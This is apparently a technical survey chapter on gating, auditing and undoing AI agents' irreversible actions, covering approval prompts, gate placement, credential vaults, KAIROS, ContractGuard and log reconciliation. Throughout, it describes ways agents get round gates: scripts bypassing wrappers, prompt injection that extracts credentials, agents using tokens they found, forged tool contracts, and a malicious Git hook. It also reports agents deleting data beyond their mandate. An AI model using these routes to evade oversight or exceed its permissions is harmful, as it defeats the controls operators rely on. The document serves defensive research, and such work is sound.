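Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they receive. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one call in 500 is a mistake, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%.

Other evidence suggests that many people don't read the prompts. In the small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

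Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. During each session, the experimenters replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

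With the figures used earlier (one mistake in 500 and a loss of $50,000), the value of a review depends heavily on who performs it:

| Reviewer | Share of mistakes caught | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|
| The careful reviewer assumed earlier | 90% | $90 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $89 |
| A tester early in a session | 17% | $17 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $5 |

A $5 review by a tired reviewer only breaks even. Adding a tester after auto mode would have helped even less. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. On these figures, a $5 human review of each action auto mode allows would save about 57 cents. The review would start to pay for itself only if each mistake cost roughly $440,000.

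Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, and the testers had little reason to protect a test environment. People may be more careful with their own data, especially if they know an action is permanent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically, but some of them may want a different plan without having spotted a danger.

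### Fewer prompts and better information

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that showing fewer prompts would help. One way is to let users grant limited permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a system designed to offer them as with ordinary prompts. The limits must be narrow, though. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules that let Claude run whole programming languages, which in practice allows almost any command.

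Prompts have to make the danger visible as well as be fewer, because even the testers with few earlier prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a command to run a setup script looks routine, even though the script can do anything. A preview could list the files the script would delete or the people who would receive a message. Cordon's shadow state already provides the information needed for a file preview.

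*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products show such previews mostly for file edits, while prompts for commands often show only the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action. A harness with two paths already has this information, so it can add "You can't undo this" to the few prompts where it is true.

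The preview shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver who trusted that explanation accepted about 54% of bad requests with or without the full summary. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. The simulated approver was designed to believe the explanation, so the experiment shows what could happen with a trusting reader, but not how common such readers are.

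There is less evidence that delays and second approvers work. A delay helps when someone is likely to notice the mistake before the delay ends, as with Railway's 48-hour window for deletions, but not when nobody checks the queue. Two people who each independently catch 13.6% of mistakes would together catch about 25%, for twice the work. They would catch fewer if each relied on the other to read the request. A second approver is more useful when the two people know different things, for example when a manager knows the purpose of a payment and an accountant knows the supplier's bank details.

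### What official guidance asks for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests approval for high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal.

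According to IMDA, approval requests should be short and state the risk, and people may have to justify high-risk decisions in writing. If an approver is unreachable or no policy covers a new kind of action, the system should refuse by default. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed controls in the software to instructions in a prompt, but it accepts model-based checks where the risk is hard to express as a rule.

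IMDA also advises organisations to monitor how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an action. Very fast responses can be a warning sign, but a low rejection rate is hard to interpret because most requests may be fine. An organisation could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers.

The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule, which applies only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer produces.

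Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. It doesn't require approval before every irreversible action. Article 14's obligations don't yet apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

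The stop function must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". For an agent, this means that the model's process must end and the harness must stop further releases and show a person any half-finished job, such as one where the deposit has been paid but the invitations have not been sent.

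## Closing the routes around the gate

A gate can check only the actions that reach it. If the harness holds every call to the booking agent's email tool but the agent can also run commands, a short script could send the confirmation unchecked. Similarly, an agent whose "delete customer" tool is blocked could still delete customers if it has a general database tool or can read a file containing an administrator's password. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume with a web request and a token it had found, so removing a delete tool would not have prevented the deletion.

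Complete mediation is the requirement that rules this out. Saltzer and Schroeder described it for computer systems in general in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): the system must check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, this means starting from the effect and listing every way to produce it:

| Route to deleting customer records | What closes it |
|---|---|
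| A delete tool | The harness sends the call to the gate |
| A general database tool | The agent's database account has no permission to delete |
| A command or script | The agent's machine can't connect to the database directly |
| A password left in a file | The password is stored where the agent can't read it |
| A job that another program runs later | The agent can't add jobs, or the jobs run with the agent's own limits |

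As *Metis* (2026) points out, different tools can produce the same effect while passing different checks, so a gate's designers should state which routes it covers.

Such lists are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system with a built-in gate for agents. In an earlier version, Son claimed that the gate covered all 123 routes. He withdrew the claim after rebuilding the test with 59 routes and finding six that reached files or other resources without passing the gate.

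### Where the gate can sit

| Position | What the gate can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatch, inside the harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the agent's earlier steps | What a script does once it is running |
| A policy gateway between the harness and remote tools | The content of each request and the user's identity | Local files, local programs and direct web requests |
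| The operating-system boundary | File operations, network connections and new programs | What an operation means, and what a remote service does next |
| The service that performs the action | The exact operation and the current state of the data | The agent's task, and anything the agent does elsewhere |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the first three positions by listing 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and working out which ones a gate in each position could check. Five of the paths bypass every position except the operating system's kernel, the central part that controls access to files and hardware. For example, a command may start a program that keeps running after the tool call has returned, and the harness doesn't check what that program does later.

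A monitor in the kernel can cover every path except tools whose effects stay in the harness's own memory, and those don't need a gate. A real product's coverage depends on which kernel events its developers chose to monitor. The experiments tested only four of the 15 paths, so the comparison relies on analysis for the other 11.

Tool dispatch is the natural place to look up an action's class, because the harness has the most information there. But pausing there for approval may stop less than the user expects. Suppose an agent asks in one step to pay a deposit, which needs approval, and to email invitations, which doesn't. The user rejects the payment and assumes nothing has happened, but the invitations went out while the approval prompt was on screen.

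*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found this behaviour in all five of the tested agent frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. When real models planned the steps, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in ordinary customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. A harness that queues every irreversible call avoids the problem, because it would queue the invitations too.

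A policy gateway is easier to manage for a company with many agents, because administrators can keep the rules in one place. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one that blocks every call unless a rule allows it. In one example, a bulk discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login record that the model can't change, but the model supplies the number of items. The rule can therefore reject an order of 40 but can't check whether the customer wanted 50.

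AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends using the same gateway to sort actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk reversible actions run without review, medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The rules apply only to calls routed through the gateway, so a script that calls a service directly avoids all three tiers.

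Controls in the service itself apply to every caller. Railway's undo window, for example, now covers even a script with a stolen token. But the principal can use only the controls that the provider offers, and an email provider can't check whether the hotel in a message is still booked. A good design therefore puts controls in several places. The harness interprets each action and determines whether to hold it, and the operating system and the service block routes around the harness.

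### What happens when a developer forgets a tool

Many harnesses send actions to the gate through a *wrapper*, a piece of code around each tool. If a developer adds a tool and forgets the wrapper, the tool works normally, so nobody notices that it skips the gate. A program can search the code for direct calls, but Khan points out that it will miss calls inside other companies' libraries and calls whose target is chosen only at run time.

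The operating system can make the same oversight harmless by letting the agent's tools connect only to the gate. A tool without a wrapper then fails the first time it tries to reach anything else, and the developer finds out immediately. Khan tested such network limits with all five Python frameworks in the study, and the operating system refused an unwrapped tool's connection each time.

Network limits don't stop a tool from writing to a shared folder that another program acts on. Khan therefore tested a stricter profile that also blocked file writes, connections between local programs and shared memory. A stand-in for an unwrapped tool could use all three channels without the profile and none with it. Agents usually need to write some files, so Khan used a separate control to allow writing in one folder only.

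### Keeping the keys away from the agent

Even a careful list of routes may be incomplete. Separate credentials protect against many of the missing ones, because an agent that reaches a service by an unexpected route still can't prove that it has permission to act. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The agent's process has no key for irreversible operations. It may have a weaker key for reading data and making reversible changes.
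2. A separate program, the *executor*, holds the stronger key. It runs where the agent can't read its memory or files.
3. The agent submits an irreversible call to the gate in the usual way.
4. After release, the gate passes the stored call to the executor, which adds the key and sends the request.
5. The executor returns the result without the key.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company made a similar change to its hosted agents. In the original design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them with a prompt injection that made the model read its own settings. Anthropic considered giving the agent credentials with narrower permissions, but that meant assuming what a model can't do with them, and the assumption might not hold as models improve. It now stores most credentials in a vault outside the container,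 and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool.

Hiding a key from the agent doesn't stop the agent from triggering the actions that the key authorizes. In Anthropic's design, the agent can push code to a shared repository without handling the access token. This protects the token from theft but doesn't block a bad push. The executor must accept irreversible calls only from the gate, or the agent can bypass the gate by calling the executor directly.

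Someone also has to remove the old credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in startup scripts, in project settings and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The remedy was a second container next to each agent, which holds all the credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credentials but can still send requests through that container, though only to approved destinations and at a limited rate.

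*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how readily an agent may use a credential it finds. The test projects contained an expired credential next to a working token with broad powers. Without a file of written rules, the coding agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found in all five runs. With the rules, no token reached the service in five runs, and a gate blocked the agent's one attempt. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the rules made the difference.

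The gate was also present in the five runs where the token worked. Across the study, it blocked all 11 requests to addresses on its forbidden list, but in these five runs the agent used the token at an address that wasn't on the list. Dhuri's own setup had a similar flaw, because it left keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, although no agent used a key that belonged to another company's agent.

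Some services don't offer limited keys, such as one that can save drafts but not send them. For these services, the executor can hold the full key and refuse any request outside a fixed list. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local program of this kind that makes web requests and remote logins for the agent, which receives only permission for a particular action.

Separate keys can't stop actions that need no key, such as deleting a local file or sending private data to a stranger's website. To hold these actions as well, the gate has to control everything that leaves the agent's machine.

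### How KAIROS holds files and network requests

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. A monitor outside the machine controls the user's working folder, the network connection and the terminal where the user gives instructions. The monitor treats tool calls and agent-written scripts alike, because both end up as file operations or network requests. The agent needs no modification, so the method also works with closed-source products.

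KAIROS stages file changes in a separate layer on top of the working folder, much like Cordon's shadow state. Network requests go through a proxy that decrypts them, so the monitor gets message content that kernel records lack. The proxy can hold a request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply. When a request fetches a web page, the agent needs the real contents, so KAIROS has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

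For each effect, the monitor reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Refuse* applies if the operator's rules forbid the effect. The monitor discards it and notifies the agent.
- *Release* applies if the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the recipient may receive the data. The monitor lets the effect out.
- *Defer* applies to everything else. The monitor holds the effect for a later decision.

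A person, another program or a language model makes that later decision. Hempel and colleagues call this decision-maker the *oracle* and used a language model in that role in their tests. The oracle can release or refuse a deferred effect, but it can't overturn a refusal under the rules.

Deferral is useful because an attack may look like ordinary work at first. In the paper's example, the agent follows an online guide's instruction to install a *hook*, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the monitor defers the change and lets the agent continue on the staged files. A monitor that could only allow or block would have to decide now, before the hook runs. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The monitor refuses that request, and the oracle now has the evidence to discard the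 hook.

Later steps may build on a deferred effect, so KAIROS holds the effect and those steps together, then commits or discards them as a group. The prototype can keep only one group open, so a second effect that needs holding forces a decision on the first. If the monitor discards the group, the real files remain unchanged, but the model's context still contains the stand-in replies. KAIROS therefore sends the agent a notice listing what didn't happen.

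### What KAIROS guarantees and what it leaves open

KAIROS gives three guarantees, whatever the agent does:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor has refused.

Here "irreversible" means visible outside the machine. This is stricter than the definition used for the four classes, which counts a released file change as reversible if the harness has a saved copy.

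KAIROS's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The controlled channels must be the only ways out of the virtual machine. The model provider must not cooperate with an attacker, because KAIROS records traffic to the provider but doesn't block it. The host computer and the monitor must also work correctly and be safe from tampering. Hempel and colleagues don't cover attacks that break out of the virtual machine, hidden signals such as the timing of requests, or harm from the text of the agent's answer.

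All three guarantees concern *confinement*, which means that effects get out only through the monitor. A monitor that released everything would satisfy them. KAIROS doesn't guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects, which is a matter of *authorisation*.

Authorisation can fail in several ways. The monitor recognises trusted addresses and secret data by comparing text, so it would miss a secret that the agent encoded before sending. The oracle reads untrusted material, which may cause it to release the wrong effect. The operator may also have trusted the wrong source.

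KAIROS's release rule doesn't depend on whether an effect is reversible. If the user's instructions include the client's address, KAIROS may release the confirmation email while the agent is still booking the hotel. A harness with two paths would need an extra rule to defer every irreversible effect until the whole task is ready.

### Tests of KAIROS

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which hostile text tries to redirect the agent. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, the results were:

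| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Progent checks tool calls against rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The gain from 82.7% to 85.1% suggests that KAIROS's protection does little to hurt performance on ordinary work. It doesn't show that KAIROS makes an agent more capable, because the gain is only about two tasks and each configuration ran once.

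A strict version that refused everything the full system would have deferred completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and its attack success rate was about the same as the full system's. Deferral and the oracle therefore doubled the number of tasks completed without a measurable loss of security.

Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks stopped, which puts KAIROS first. That score doesn't depend on how much damage an attack does. If a finished task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 comes with an attack, the figures above make KAIROS a better choice than CaMeL unless a successful attack costs more than about $94,000. For an agent that can make large payments, CaMeL's lower rate of successful attacks could justify leaving more tasks unfinished.

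KAIROS showed weaknesses on two harder benchmarks. On AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what to do as it works, KAIROS cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often needed the real result of a held effect. On AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites the hostile text after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

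These benchmarks have simulated tools, so the researchers connected KAIROS to them through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. The results therefore measure authorisation but don't test whether an agent could escape. The decisions were also easier than at the real boundary, because the adapter gave the monitor each tool's name and the policy stated whether that tool was reversible. At the real boundary, booking a hotel and cancelling it may be two similar requests to the same website, and the monitor has to tell them apart by their contents.

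Measured separately, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The oracle increased the amount of text that models processed by 17.7% in ordinary runs.

### When a tool's description is false

A gate may cover every route and still make the wrong decision because a tool behaves differently from its description. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) studies a gate that reads a *contract* for each tool, which lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate plans the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. It shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, so the model can't call a dangerous tool that is hidden from it.

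An attacker can defeat this gate by changing a tool's contract, without sending the false contract directly to the model. Suppose the user wants a summary of an email, and the attacker has changed the contract of the "send email" tool so that it appears to need no inputs and to produce the summary in one step. The gate selects the tool because it appears to offer the shortest plan, and shows it to the model. Hostile text in the email can then persuade the model to use it. In the tests, this attack worked for all eight high-risk tools. Lowering only a tool's risk label never worked when the tool was not part of the plan.

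A harness with two paths is more vulnerable to false labels because it has no planning step to exclude irrelevant tools. In the Atomix test, one wrong class was enough to leak emails.

Iyer and Suresh Babu's defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The contract has a trusted signature | An outsider has replaced the contract |
| The contract matches a trusted reference copy | A signed contract claims powers the tool shouldn't have |
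| The tool's output matches its declared effects | A tool with an accurate-looking contract returns an approval it had no right to give |

The researchers tried all 256 combinations of changes their attacker could make for each vulnerable tool. An attack succeeded against seven of the eight tools with only the first two checks, but no attack succeeded with all three. In tests with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the false contracts worked on every model without ContractGuard and on none with it.

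All of this depends on the reference copy being correct. If an attacker can alter it, ContractGuard will change accurate contracts to match the altered copy. Someone also has to verify that the original contract was accurate, since a signature shows only who approved it.

The third check comes too late to stop an irreversible effect. ContractGuard compares a tool's output with its contract after the tool has run, and drops any undeclared result so that the gate won't use it in later decisions. If a tool declared as an address lookup also sends a message, the message has already gone by then. The tests didn't include this kind of harm, because the tools changed only a simulated list of facts. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore recommend combining ContractGuard with a safeguard that acts before the effect is final, such as a trial run, a restricted sandbox or human confirmation.

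The right choice depends on where the tool runs. If the address lookup runs inside a virtual machine like the one in KAIROS, its message has to pass through the proxy, which can hold it. If it runs on another company's server, the monitor can inspect only the request to that server and can't stop what the server does next. The principal can still limit the damage by not giving that server a key to the email account and by sending it only the name to look up.

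## Testing and proving that the separation holds

A gate may cover every known route and still fail because of a crash, a bug or a false label. An operator who relies on the two paths needs evidence for four properties, and no single method supplies all of it:

| Property | Method | What someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible effect has a recorded approval | Audit reconciliation | Compare the log with independently observed changes |
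| Every effect recorded as done really happened | Audit reconciliation and fault injection | Make the same comparison after deliberate crashes and lost replies |
| The undo works for every action labelled reversible | Recovery drills | Run the undo on test data and inspect the result |
| No call can skip review | Proof | Derive it from the harness's code for every possible call |

Tests find only the failures someone thought to look for. A proof covers every case, but only within its model of the software.

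### Matching the log to the changes

Metere proposes a way to check a gate by comparing its log with what changed. For every irreversible call, the harness goes through four steps:

1. *Request.* The agent asks to run an operation, and the harness records the request.
2. *Decide.* A component called the *broker* approves or denies the call, and the harness records the decision and who made it. The broker can be a person, a fixed policy or a remote service.
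3. *Execute.* If the broker approved the call, the harness runs it and records either a success or an error.
4. *Audit.* A shared request number links these records into one history of the call.

After the run, a program makes two lists. D contains the changes that actually occurred, and S contains the execution records marked as successful. Each entry consists of an operation and its target. The log passes if

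D = S

which means that both lists contain the same entries, the same number of times.

Suppose that the log for the business trip looks like this:

| Request | Operation and target | Decision | Execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Email the client | Approved | Success |
| 42 | Delete itinerary-old | Approved | Success |
| 43 | Pay the venue | Denied | None |
| 44 | Email the hotel | Approved | Error |

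The mail server's own records show one email, to the client. A comparison of the folder before and after the run shows that itinerary-new has disappeared, while itinerary-old is still there. The two lists are therefore:

S = {email the client, delete itinerary-old}

D = {email the client, delete itinerary-new}

Only the deletion causes a mismatch. Requests 43 and 44 have no success records and had no effect. An entry only in D is a change with no success record, perhaps because a script bypassed the gate. An entry only in S is a recorded effect that never happened, because someone forged the record or the tool failed silently. Here there is one of each, so the approved deletion probably hit the wrong file.

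Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, labels this pattern "wrong target". But a silent failure and an unrelated bypass in the same run would look identical, so a person still has to investigate.

Matching lists don't prove that anyone approved the actions. S contains execution records, so the lists would still match if a buggy harness ran a call without asking the broker and then logged a success. A second check should confirm that each execution record has an approval with the same request number and an earlier time.

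### Where the observed changes come from

The comparison is useful only if D comes from a different source than S. If the harness fills both lists from the tool's reply, a false "success" appears in both and the log passes. The mail server's records, a bank statement and a scan of the disk are better sources. The program that makes the comparison also needs to be independent of the gate. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a checker that shares no decision-making code with the gate, so a bug in the gate's rules doesn't automatically carry over to the checker.

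Someone also has to decide which objects to watch, and D has to cover everything the agent could reach, which may be much more than it was supposed to change. In the Claude Code incident, a scan of the mirror alone would have missed all 48,218 live files. Scanning only before and after the run also misses any file the agent created and deleted in between.

On a local computer, a monitor can record *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system. *Tether* (2026) uses these calls to infer what a coding agent is doing, even when the agent runs arbitrary commands. On two benchmarks it caught every violation of its rules, with false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases. Those figures cover only runs whose actions Tether could model, so they don't measure how often an agent does something Tether can't interpret.

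### What 27,000 simulated runs show

Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs, with two to eight agents working on 10 to 200 files. The agents proposed a mix of reads and destructive writes. One run in five had no fault. In each of the others, the simulation introduced one of four faults halfway through:

- a write that bypassed the gate
- a forged success record
- an approved call that did nothing
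- an approved call that hit the wrong target

The check flagged all 21,600 faults and raised no false alarm in the 5,400 clean runs.

Any correct implementation would produce this result, because each fault makes D and S differ by definition, and a correct comparison of two lists always detects a difference. For the same reason, the number of agents and files did not affect the results. The runs confirm only that the check is mechanical and that its code works.

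They don't measure whether the agents were safe, because the broker approved every request, including destructive ones. An agent could have deleted all the files and still passed if the log recorded each deletion.

The criterion also misses several kinds of harm:

- **Wrong content.** The traveller approves a short confirmation to the client, and the agent sends the client a confidential price list. The operation and target still match.
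- **Leaks through reading.** An agent may send private data out through a channel that neither the log nor the scan covers.
- **Other people's changes.** If an attacker changes the same file that the agent had permission to change, the lists may still match. A colleague's ordinary edit can cause a false alarm.
- **Wrong order.** An email that goes out before its approval produces the same entries as one that goes out afterwards.

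Binding each approval to a hash of the exact call, as described earlier, lets the check detect changed content if the receiving service also reports what it received. The comparison happens after the action takes effect, so no version of the check can take back an email, but it can reveal a broken gate before many more calls pass through.

### Verification levels and fewer prompts

Metere uses the same criterion to decide when a harness may stop asking for approval. It applies to the skills that an agent loads. Each skill has a *verification level*, which the operator sets before the session starts:

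| Level | Evidence | Irreversible calls that need a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and signed a list of what it may do | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial test runs in which D = S | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within the list | Those outside the list |

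The agent can't raise a level or edit a skill during a session, and any change to a tested skill cancels its test result. At the tested and formal levels, the harness also compares D and S between rounds and ends the session if they differ. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration.

The step from unverified to declared accounts for the entire reduction in prompts, and it depends on one reviewer's judgement. The later levels provide better evidence but don't remove any more prompts. This is a weakness, because an operator who wants fewer prompts has no reason to run the tests.

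The exemption also covers every call on the list, whatever its content. A skill with permission to email the client could send the price list without a prompt, and the tests would not catch this because D = S does not account for content. The exemption is therefore reasonable for narrow, low-value actions, such as posting a build result to one channel. For payments or messages with free text, the gate should keep its checks even if the skill has passed every test.

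### Causing faults on purpose

A log that matches the world in normal operation may not match it after a crash. *Fault injection* means causing a failure at a chosen moment and then inspecting both the log and the world. Atomix did this by stopping its system around an effect.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, carried out a more detailed test. Two models had produced 96 responses that asked for one of three operations: adding an alert, updating a ticket or moving a case to a new state. Xu replayed these responses through several versions of a harness while causing ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies, failed log writes and edited logs. The target system kept its own record of every effect, separate from the harness's log. This made it possible to distinguish three outcomes:

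- A *lost* effect is one that the harness reports as complete although nothing happened.
- An *orphaned* effect happened, but the harness has no final record of it.
- An outcome is *ambiguous* if the harness can't determine whether the effect happened.

The table compares the full harness with versions that lacked a safeguard:

| Missing safeguard | Result without it | Result with the full harness |
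|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls without valid permission | 100 of 100 unauthorised actions took effect | 0 of 100 |
| Protection against repeats | 117 of 200 effects happened more than once | 0 of 200 |
| A lasting record of pending and completed actions | 170 of 170 effects orphaned | 0 of 170 |
| Checking with the target after a crash | 100 of 100 outcomes ambiguous | 0 of 100 |
| Sealed logs | 0 of 89 edits to the log detected | 89 of 89 |

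The 170 orphaned effects follow partly from the definition, since a harness that keeps no final records will always lack them. The ambiguous outcomes are more informative. That version still had its log and idempotency keys, and it never repeated an effect. But after each crash it couldn't determine whether the effect had happened, because it never queried the target. Idempotency keys make it safe to retry a payment, but they don't show whether the payment went through.

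The full harness handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. On Windows, the typical delay rose by about 91 milliseconds per action, which is small next to the seconds a model takes to respond. When Xu made the harness fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the harness does not mark an action as complete without evidence. Someone would have to settle those actions by hand.

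Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but they came from only 24 constructed cases and one simulated target. The results reliably show what this harness does under these faults, but they don't give a failure rate for real services, which may ignore idempotency keys or have no way to look up an earlier request.

### Separating the agent's mistakes from the harness's

When a run with a fault fails, the agent may simply have been unable to do the task. *UndoBench* deals with this by running each task twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. It then counts only the tasks that the agent can do:

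recovery rate = (successes both with and without the fault) / (successes without the fault)

In the paper's main experiment, the service completed each change but its reply to the agent was lost. Without this fault, agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs (84%). With the fault, they succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, a recovery rate of 47%. Simple retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. Adding idempotency keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that honoured the keys. The two models tested were small and are now old, but using a stronger model would not change which services honour the keys.

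A false success is harder to detect than a lost reply. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. The recorded effect never happened, and the agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

An agent may repeat the false report because it has not yet seen the evidence against it. Across their four kinds of fault, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and contradicting evidence eventually appeared. In 27 of them, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information. For a harness with a gate, the test should therefore require the harness to read the result back before it reports success, whether or not the model initiates that check.

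### Recovery drills

A *recovery drill* runs the undo function before anyone needs it. Public reports suggest that many undo functions would fail one. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using a recovery feature during real work with agents. Recovery was complete in 19 cases, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in ten. Rollback fully restored the earlier state in only one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27.

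These reports are more useful as a list of cases to test than as a measure of failure rates, because most come from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. For example, one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes to the project. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

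Before a drill starts, someone has to list the state that must be restored. Otherwise, two people could run the same drill and disagree about the result. In their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared the branch, the files, the changes waiting for the next commit and the markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's internal history of branch movements. They also found that deleting a newly created database table can leave behind an empty internal table that the database uses for numbering rows. This counts as a failed undo only if the list covers internal tables.

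A drill should also vary the conditions, because an undo may work for one kind of data but not another. In browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored the text in a plain text box in one setup, but lost the text in a richer editor in the same browser.

Repeating an easy drill adds little. By the rule of thumb given earlier, thirty successes in a row still allow a failure rate of about 10%, and they provide no evidence about conditions that never came up. It is more useful to vary the conditions across the thirty runs, for example by including a later edit, an expired backup, a lost permission or a crash halfway through the undo.

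Teams need to rehearse compensating actions as much as restoring saved files, but many would have none to test. Hapuarachchi examined 38 agent runtimes and coding harnesses in practical use and found none that could compensate for effects an agent had already had on outside systems.

### Tokens that a tool needs in order to act

No number of tests can show that every possible call goes through review. To guarantee this, L3M, Amazon's harness written in Lean, relies on proofs and on a design that makes some calls impossible to write.

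Every L3M function that reaches the outside world takes a *capability token* as an argument. A token is a value that only one part of the harness can create, and it contains its own limits. The function that fetches web pages, for example, needs a network token, which lists the permitted websites. When a session starts, L3M creates tokens only for the powers a person has granted the agent. If the grant doesn't include the network, no network token exists, and L3M doesn't offer the model any tool that needs one.

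A tool's code won't compile if it makes the call without the right token. A program the agent writes gets only the tokens the agent already has. Hostile text on a web page can change the model's tool calls, but it can't create a token.

Eisenach and colleagues have proved several properties of the checks in this code:

| Theorem | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L3M creates a token only for a power that the grant includes | Lean's proof checker | A check during the build, not a proof, prevents forged tokens |
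| Under the default setting, L3M always reviews a tool if nobody can undo its effects and no token limits its reach | Lean's proof checker | Review can approve a bad call, and an operator can turn it off |
| L3M can restore the exact contents that a journaled edit replaced | Lean's proof checker, and the assumption that Git returns the data it stored | Saved contents eventually expire, and effects outside the computer remain |

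An edit is *journaled* if L3M has saved the file's earlier contents. The proof builds on the definition of a reversible action, which is that running the action and then its inverse restores the earlier state. A file edit specifies the contents the file must have beforehand and the contents it will have afterward, and the reverse operation swaps the two. In this model, the undo does not run if someone has changed the file since the edit, because the file no longer has the required contents.

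The theorem about review doesn't cover the exception described earlier for tools with limited reach, such as the one that pushes code to an approved repository, so "review cannot be skipped" holds only for the calls that L3M's rule selects. A harness that sends every irreversible action to the gate would need a stronger theorem.

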